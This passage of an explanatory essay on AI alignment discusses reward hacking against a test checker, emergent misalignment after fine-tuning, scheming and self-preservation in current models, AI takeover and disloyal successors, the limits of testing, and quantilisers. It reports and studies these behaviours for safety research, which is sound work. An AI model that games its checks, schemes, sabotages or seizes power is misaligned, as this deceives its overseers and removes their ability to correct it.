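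The collapse at J = −0.1 was seen in only one setting, and answer length may also have contributed. If failing models wrote longer answers, more answers would have exceeded the length limit and automatically received zero, lowering J further. In theory, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point would prevent a complete collapse and lead instead to a stable mixture of right and wrong answers. With a negative J, that mixture would still be worse than the starting model.

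### When the checker has a favourite mistake

Rad and colleagues' checker made its mistakes at random, so no particular wrong answer was sure to pass. Tests of real programs, however, miss the same errors every time, so a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs will always pass without solving the problem.

Suppose right answers pass 90% of the time, ordinary wrong answers pass 10% of the time, and a rare trick always passes. At first, 20% of the model's answers are right, 79.9% are ordinary wrong answers and 0.1% use the trick. The table applies the forager's exponential rule, with the pass rate as the proxy score g.

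| Strength of optimisation k | Right answers | Share of wrong answers that pass | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 92% | 19% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 98.5% | 92% | −0.02 |
| 20 | 96% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 50 | 57% | 100% | −0.10 |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | −0.10 |

J falls as optimisation increases, even though the checker stays the same. Optimisation removes the ordinary mistakes first, so the checker misses a growing share of the wrong answers that remain. J reaches zero at about k = 9.7, exactly where the share of right answers peaks. More power alone is therefore enough to cross the threshold in the mismatch.

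This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory, which allows error rates to change during training, although the researchers held those rates fixed in their experiments. It makes their advice to measure J early less reassuring, since a value of 0.8 at the start wouldn't have revealed the problem. A developer who kept measuring J would have had plenty of warning. At k = 10 the model looks almost perfect, but nearly all its remaining mistakes pass the tests. To notice that, someone would have to identify the wrong answers, which are 1.5% of the total, without relying on the checker.

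### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A model that uses the same trick every time fails consistently. Other failures look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind by giving it the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is its *incoherence*. A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If its estimates of some number are 3 too high on average and have a standard deviation of 4, its mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, and its incoherence is 16/25, or 64%. If it improves until its estimates are 1 too high on average with a standard deviation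 of 2, its error falls to 5, but its incoherence rises to 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for more of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less coherent.

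As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

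Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo their effects.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, people who expect a powerful optimiser to go straight to the proxy optimum are overestimating how well it optimises. But the researchers also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between the training objective and the intended one. They worry that such a mismatch, where it exists, would come to cause most of the error as more capable models eliminate the other sources.

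For example, suppose a wrong objective contributes a bias of 1 at every level of capability, and the model has no other bias. If its variance falls from 16 to 4 to 0.25 as it improves, its incoherence (the share of its error that comes from variance) falls from 94% to 80% to 20%. The model's errors look mostly random for most of its development, and then the wrong objective accounts for most of the remaining error, even though the bias never grew.

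The measure also doesn't detect goals directly. A model that always makes the same mistake in a physics problem has a large bias, but that doesn't mean it is pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that cheats in a different way on every attempt might have a large variance even though its goal never changes.

### Misalignment that spreads

Some failures affect much more than the behaviour that training rewarded. In *emergent misalignment*, developers fine-tune a finished model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) using harmful material about one narrow subject, and it begins to give harmful answers about others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models. Each answered 168 prompts from outside its training subject, eight times per prompt. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the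 sports model.

The researchers also measured how fine-tuning changed the relative likelihood of two pre-written answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In a set of 50 pairs, the misaligned answer became relatively more likely in all 50 for the medical and finance models and in 49 for the sports model. The strong result for the medical model is unsurprising, because the researchers selected those pairs from its own output, but the other two models shifted in the same direction. In a further ten pairs, each model shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine.

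So the change was systematic, although the models still gave acceptable answers most of the time. The medical model's 26.8% rate of misaligned answers doesn't show how consistent its failures were. If it had the same 26.8% chance of failing on every prompt, 73% of its squared error would be variance, and anyone who asked a question a few times would probably see the problem. If it always failed on about a quarter of the prompts and never on the rest, none of the error would be variance, and someone who happened to ask only the other questions would never see the problem.

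These measurements compare each model only before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the misalignment appeared gradually or suddenly. They do show that the answer could depend on the measure. Suppose that a misaligned answer starts out a hundredth as likely as an aligned one, and that training raises this to a tenth, then a half, then double. A test that records only the model's most likely answer would find no misalignment at the first three stages and complete misalignment at the fourth. A test that compares the two likelihoods would detect the change from the start.

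### Coarse measurements

The same objection applies to any claim that a system has changed suddenly. A smooth change can look like a jump if the measure has only two values or gives no credit until everything is right. For example, if an agent can exploit a flaw in its reward only by getting 20 steps right in a row, it can seem to gain this ability suddenly even though its accuracy on each step has improved gradually.

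| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the exploit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The number of completed exploits would stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly, even if performance on the separate steps improved steadily. Someone who measured those steps could have calculated the rapid rise in advance.

The harm is still real. If the exploit shuts down an electricity grid, people care whether the agent completes it, so a count of completed exploits is the right measure of harm. The objection is that a sudden change in one measure may have been predictable from another. But to get that warning, the observer needs to know which steps to measure, which is difficult for an exploit nobody has thought of.

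The objection applies only weakly to Pan and colleagues, because their true rewards were not simply pass or fail. The average commute, for example, can rise by any amount. But their comparison was coarse in another way, because they could train only a limited number of networks. When they later used their results to test methods for detecting bad behaviour, they left out any network whose true reward was too ambiguous to classify. That left 23 networks for the car on the ramp, and they classed 7 of these as problematic. There may be a range of network sizes at which the car sometimes merges and sometimes waits.

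Averages can cause the opposite mistake by making sudden failures look gradual. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 kinds of question, and for each kind it suddenly switches from a good answer to an exploit at some point in training. If those points are spread evenly over training, the average quality of its answers declines in a straight line. A person who asked only one kind of question would see no decline until the answers abruptly became bad. Gao and colleagues averaged true value over many prompts, so their smooth curves don't rule out such sudden changes.

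## Whether tests of weaker systems predict stronger ones

Developers have to decide whether to build a stronger system before they can test it. If misalignment grows in proportion to power, as the fixed-angle view holds, they can measure it in a weaker system and calculate how much harm it will do in a stronger one. If strong optimisation leads to a different kind of behaviour, as the regime-change view holds, the same measurements are consistent with both a safe outcome and a disastrous one.

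### How far a measurement reaches

If testers find that a system's true value matches a steady gain to within 1%, there could still be an undetected loss that grows faster than the gain. In the ball model with costly sideways movement, the gain grows with power r and the loss with r², so the loss as a share of the gain doubles each time power doubles. If that share is at most 1% now, the loss can't cancel the gain until the system is 100 times as powerful. But the testers can only work this out if they know how the gain and loss grow with power. The table shows what the same measurement would imply if the loss grew in other ways.

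| How the loss grows | Increase in power that could cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| With r² | 100 times |
| With r³ | 10 times |
| With r⁵ | 3.2 times |
| With r¹¹ | 1.6 times |
| No loss below a threshold, then a large one | Any increase at all |

Precise measurements at several levels of power would help testers estimate the exponent, but they wouldn't reveal a threshold above those levels. For example, the school with a 12° mismatch has perfect results until it can gain 37.6 unearned marks by tampering.

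Extrapolation has sometimes worked. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to results from selecting among up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for up to 60,000. But their formula depends on d, the distance from the model's starting behaviour, and searching 60 times as many answers increased d by only about a third, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Testers could extrapolate past a threshold if they knew the shape of the option set. Suppose outside examiners prevent the school from gaining more than 30 unearned marks. Tampering then beats teaching only at angles above 14.9°, so a measured angle of 12° is reassuring if it is accurate to within two degrees. This assumes that teaching and tampering are still the school's only options.

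Knowing how common extreme errors are would also help. If 10,000 test answers contain no serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But they would probably have missed a flaw that affects one answer in a million. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten million answers would almost certainly have some flawed answers to choose from, and would pick one if the flaw raised that answer's score enough. If the testers knew that errors were independent of true value and had tails as light as a bell curve's, they would have much less reason to worry about answers they hadn't seen.

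Neither kind of knowledge covers options that only the stronger system has. Nobody could have foreseen the problem with sucralose from data on the five natural foods, however extensive. To extrapolate to new options, developers would need some limit on them, such as a guarantee that the proxy's error is small for every new option. Nobody can even list the options open to an AI that can write programs and use the internet.

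### Many small steps

Developers who can't predict how a much stronger AI will behave from tests of a weaker one might still be able to get there through many small extrapolations. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that this could be enough. It accepts that an AI with control of military technology would have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that say "you are so helpful", but argues that AI systems could help people approach that level of power gradually, with each system responsible only for making a slightly more capable successor trustworthy.

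In the post's main example, developers start with AI systems that follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask these systems to create one that people can trust with 24-month projects. That system then creates another that people can trust with work outside AI research, such as diplomacy. After many rounds, the systems are far more capable than the original ones and follow instructions in far more situations.

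The post suggests that a system that can manage only 12-month projects could judge a 24-month one by having many copies work together on the assessment. The copies could also collect difficult forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers from the system in training, which would let them grade answers they could never have produced. To illustrate how much work copies could do, the post describes 10,000 copies of a trustworthy researcher running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of human work every year.

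The early systems only need to follow instructions on research tasks. They don't need to be good enough to rule the world, a standard that most humans would fail, according to the post. One of them might be able to seize power by secretly building a disloyal successor, but it would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it was trained on. An AI put in charge of an army and told to do what it thinks best is in a far less familiar situation.

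This argument builds on earlier work by Christiano and on Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, much as a breeder can correct faults in each generation. The researcher Sam Marks adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to respond. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies similar reasoning to early general-purpose systems. It compares safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

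### Whether small errors add up

One reader of the post asked what would happen if alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each step. Its chance of surviving 50 steps would be 36%, and its chance of surviving 100 would be 13%. But if each generation made the next step safer, so that the risk started at 2% and halved at every step, the chance of surviving any number of steps would stay above 96%.

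Even if the risk falls with each step, failure can still be certain eventually. A reader of a later essay by Yudkowsky pointed out that this happens if the risk falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the step. But failure may take a long time. With a 2% risk at the first step, 1% at the second, 0.67% at the third, and so on, the chance of surviving a million steps is still about 75%.

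Alignment may also decay gradually. Suppose each system's goals differ by 5° from those of the system that built it. If every error is in the same direction, the total difference reaches 90° after 18 steps. If the errors are in random directions in a space with many dimensions, they partly cancel, and the total is about 47° after 100 steps. If people halve the accumulated angle after each step, it never exceeds 10°.

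To make that correction, people have to compare each system with the true objective. If each system checks its successor only against itself, and accepts a difference of 5°, every successor passes and nobody notices the drift. The argument for small steps therefore also requires a fixed reference point and a way to measure each system's distance from it, even when the systems do work that people can't judge.

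According to the post, oversight should keep up because more capable systems also do more of the overseeing. A critic replied that greater capability brings new kinds of problem, and that solving one may not help with the next. For example, a system that no longer makes up facts isn't much better at stopping another system from flattering its users. The critic compared this to computer security, where engineers fix holes but new features create others, so the number doesn't reliably fall towards zero. Another reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, described the problem as one of control, where the outcome depends on whether people can correct errors faster than a system goes off course.

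In 2025 the two sides argued over what existing models showed. The post's author thought that current models' drive to follow instructions carried over well to new situations, though they also had less welcome drives such as self-preservation. The author also thought that models rarely schemed, and that a model that rarely schemes will usually report others that do. A researcher on a study of covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini objected that training had reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, even though these models were easy cases. The lower rate is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter, because the argument for small steps requires correction to outpace new problems for many generations of models.

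### The step that nobody can reverse

MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argues in *The Problem* that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. People would then first face those problems in a system that could kill everyone, so they couldn't learn from a failure and try again. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he thinks people could overcome the difficulties he lists if they had a century and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have neither.

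MIRI compares testing an AI to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. An AI that wants to take over has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. A good theory might connect behaviour in training with behaviour afterwards, but the only full test of it would be to give a superintelligence a real opportunity to take over.

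This objection applies even if each increase in ability is small, because a slight increase could be enough to turn a hopeless takeover attempt into a successful one. The AI might also gain an opportunity to take over without any increase in ability, for example if someone gave it access to a new network.

In May 2026 Yudkowsky used the history of space probes to argue that earlier experience and built-in repair systems don't remove the danger. One example in his essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to fix a battery problem, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and they never regained contact. An AI that damages the process people use to correct it would cause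 a similar problem.

NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during 11 months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the parts in a vacuum chamber, but not for 11 months without gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that they had learned a great deal from previous probes, and that the mission might have failed sooner without those lessons, but they still hadn't learned enough to prevent the loss.

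Carlsmith had already tried to define a first critical try in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. Carlsmith therefore thinks a separate argument is needed to show that people can't learn enough from such practice.

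He also thinks some critical tries might be avoidable. If people spread power widely enough, perhaps no single AI would ever be able to take over the world. Preventing a group of AIs from gaining that ability together would be harder, because people may need some of them to keep the others in check. Even without coordinating, many AIs could overwhelm people by seeking power at about the same time.

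Readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay argued at length over whether Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith had misrepresented him. Several concluded that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from experiments on weaker systems will still apply when it matters. Both sides accept that such experiments teach people something and that some mistakes would be permanent. Space probes show that too little can carry over, but we can't work out from them how much will carry over from one AI to the next.

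People also disagree about how capable the AI helpers have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted in the post, argue in their book that an AI would have to surpass humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody could trust such an AI until the problem was solved. The post's author replies that many copies of an AI that people trust with one-year projects might be enough. A critic doubted that such an AI would be as safe as it sounds, because useful research takes general reasoning, and an AI capable of that could also question why it was following instructions.

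### Where good behaviour has to hold

Carlsmith argues that an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets. If he is right, the dispute is narrower. He compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs rather than creating the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat may be fine for recognising cats but produce a bizarre image, because only creating the image involves searching for the concept's extremes.

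Carlsmith makes the same point with two AIs, one that values honesty and one that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts must differ somewhere, but it doesn't follow that they differ when the AI has a chance to seize power, or that the second AI would take that chance if they did. Two people can disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in practice. He knows of arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to accept correction leads to a takeover.

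This reply is strongest if the AI isn't looking for exceptions to its own rules. Suppose an AI's sense of honesty wrongly approves 1% of dangerous plans. If the AI searches through 1,000 dangerous plans for one that its sense of honesty approves, and the errors are independent, it has a more than 99.99% chance of finding one. Carlsmith recognises this problem, and one of his readers thought current training would produce an AI with this conflict between its task and its rules. So even for an AI that only follows instructions, the danger depends partly on how hard it optimises.

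Carlsmith also questions how large the change from safe to dangerous situations has to be. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test and train it at that fixed level before giving it dangerous options. They might keep training it on the tasks it does after deployment. In the most favourable case, they would check a random sample of its real tasks, and the AI couldn't tell which ones. The tests would then cover the same situations as its real work, unlike MIRI's board game.

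Ruling out rare disasters would still take very many random checks. Even if 10,000 checks found no failures, a million unchecked tasks could include about 300. To be confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million checks with no failures. Carlsmith hopes that AIs of intermediate ability will help people find a better method before anyone builds superintelligence.

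### Choosing from the top fraction

People on either side could also accept a limit on how hard a system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that maximises its stock market winnings without regard to whether it causes a crash. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* as an alternative to such maximisers.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans competent human traders might make. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1% if q is 0.01), and picks one at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

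If a plan has probability p in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser chooses it with probability p/q if it is in the top fraction q, and never otherwise. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability multiplied by its harm, so as long as no plan's harm is negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. At q = 0.01, that is 100 times. If one human plan in a million would crash the market, the quantiliser then has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. A maximiser would choose one every time if crashing the market were the most profitable option.

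This limit holds for any angle between the proxy and the true objective, and for any kind of error. Quantilising also protects against new options, because a quantiliser never chooses anything with zero probability in the trusted distribution. A forager that trusted the five natural foods equally and used q = 0.2 would always eat honey, even if sweetened water were available. But it would also never try a new food that was nutritious.

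Taylor also proved that quantilising gives the highest expected proxy score for a given limit on how much more likely any action can become, as *When to use quantilization* explains. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as a single random draw would, and neither does choosing the best of 100 random plans. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the quantiliser averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

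The next table shows the trade-off between usefulness and safety if proxy scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the trusted plans have hidden harms that average 0.001 on the same scale. True value is the proxy score minus the hidden harm.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
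| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds only 0.7 to the average score but allows ten times as much hidden harm. The last column shows the worst case, and the true value could be much better. Someone who holds the fixed-angle view might think q = 0.01 is needlessly cautious, but would lose only part of the gain by using it. Someone who holds the regime-change view would be glad to avoid the proxy optimum.

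Limiting a quantiliser reduces its usefulness much more when the task is beyond what the trusted distribution normally achieves. If human researchers would produce a working cure only once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to find one reliably. At that q, a disastrous plan that people would produce once in a million attempts could become certain, so the guarantee gives no protection. The same is true whenever q is no larger than the chance of disaster in the trusted distribution.

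Repeated use also weakens a quantiliser's limit on risk. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash over 10,000 independent decisions could reach 63%. The problem is worse when harm requires a particular combination of decisions. A quantiliser that makes ten decisions separately, picking from the top 10% each time, could make a harmful combination ten billion times as likely. Choosing all ten together from the top 10% of complete plans limits the increase to ten times, but developers then need a trusted distribution of complete plans.

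The calculation also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only do harm. Suppose half the trusted plans do 10 units of hidden good and the other half do 10 units of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful half has the higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always chooses a harmful plan. Developers would have to limit the harms without subtracting the benefits, which is difficult for actions whose effects spread for years.

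Finally, a quantiliser needs a trusted distribution of plans. Humans are the obvious source, but an AI could produce far more plans. If one in 100 of the AI's plans were sabotage, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could choose sabotage every time, so developers would first have to find out how often the AI produces such plans.
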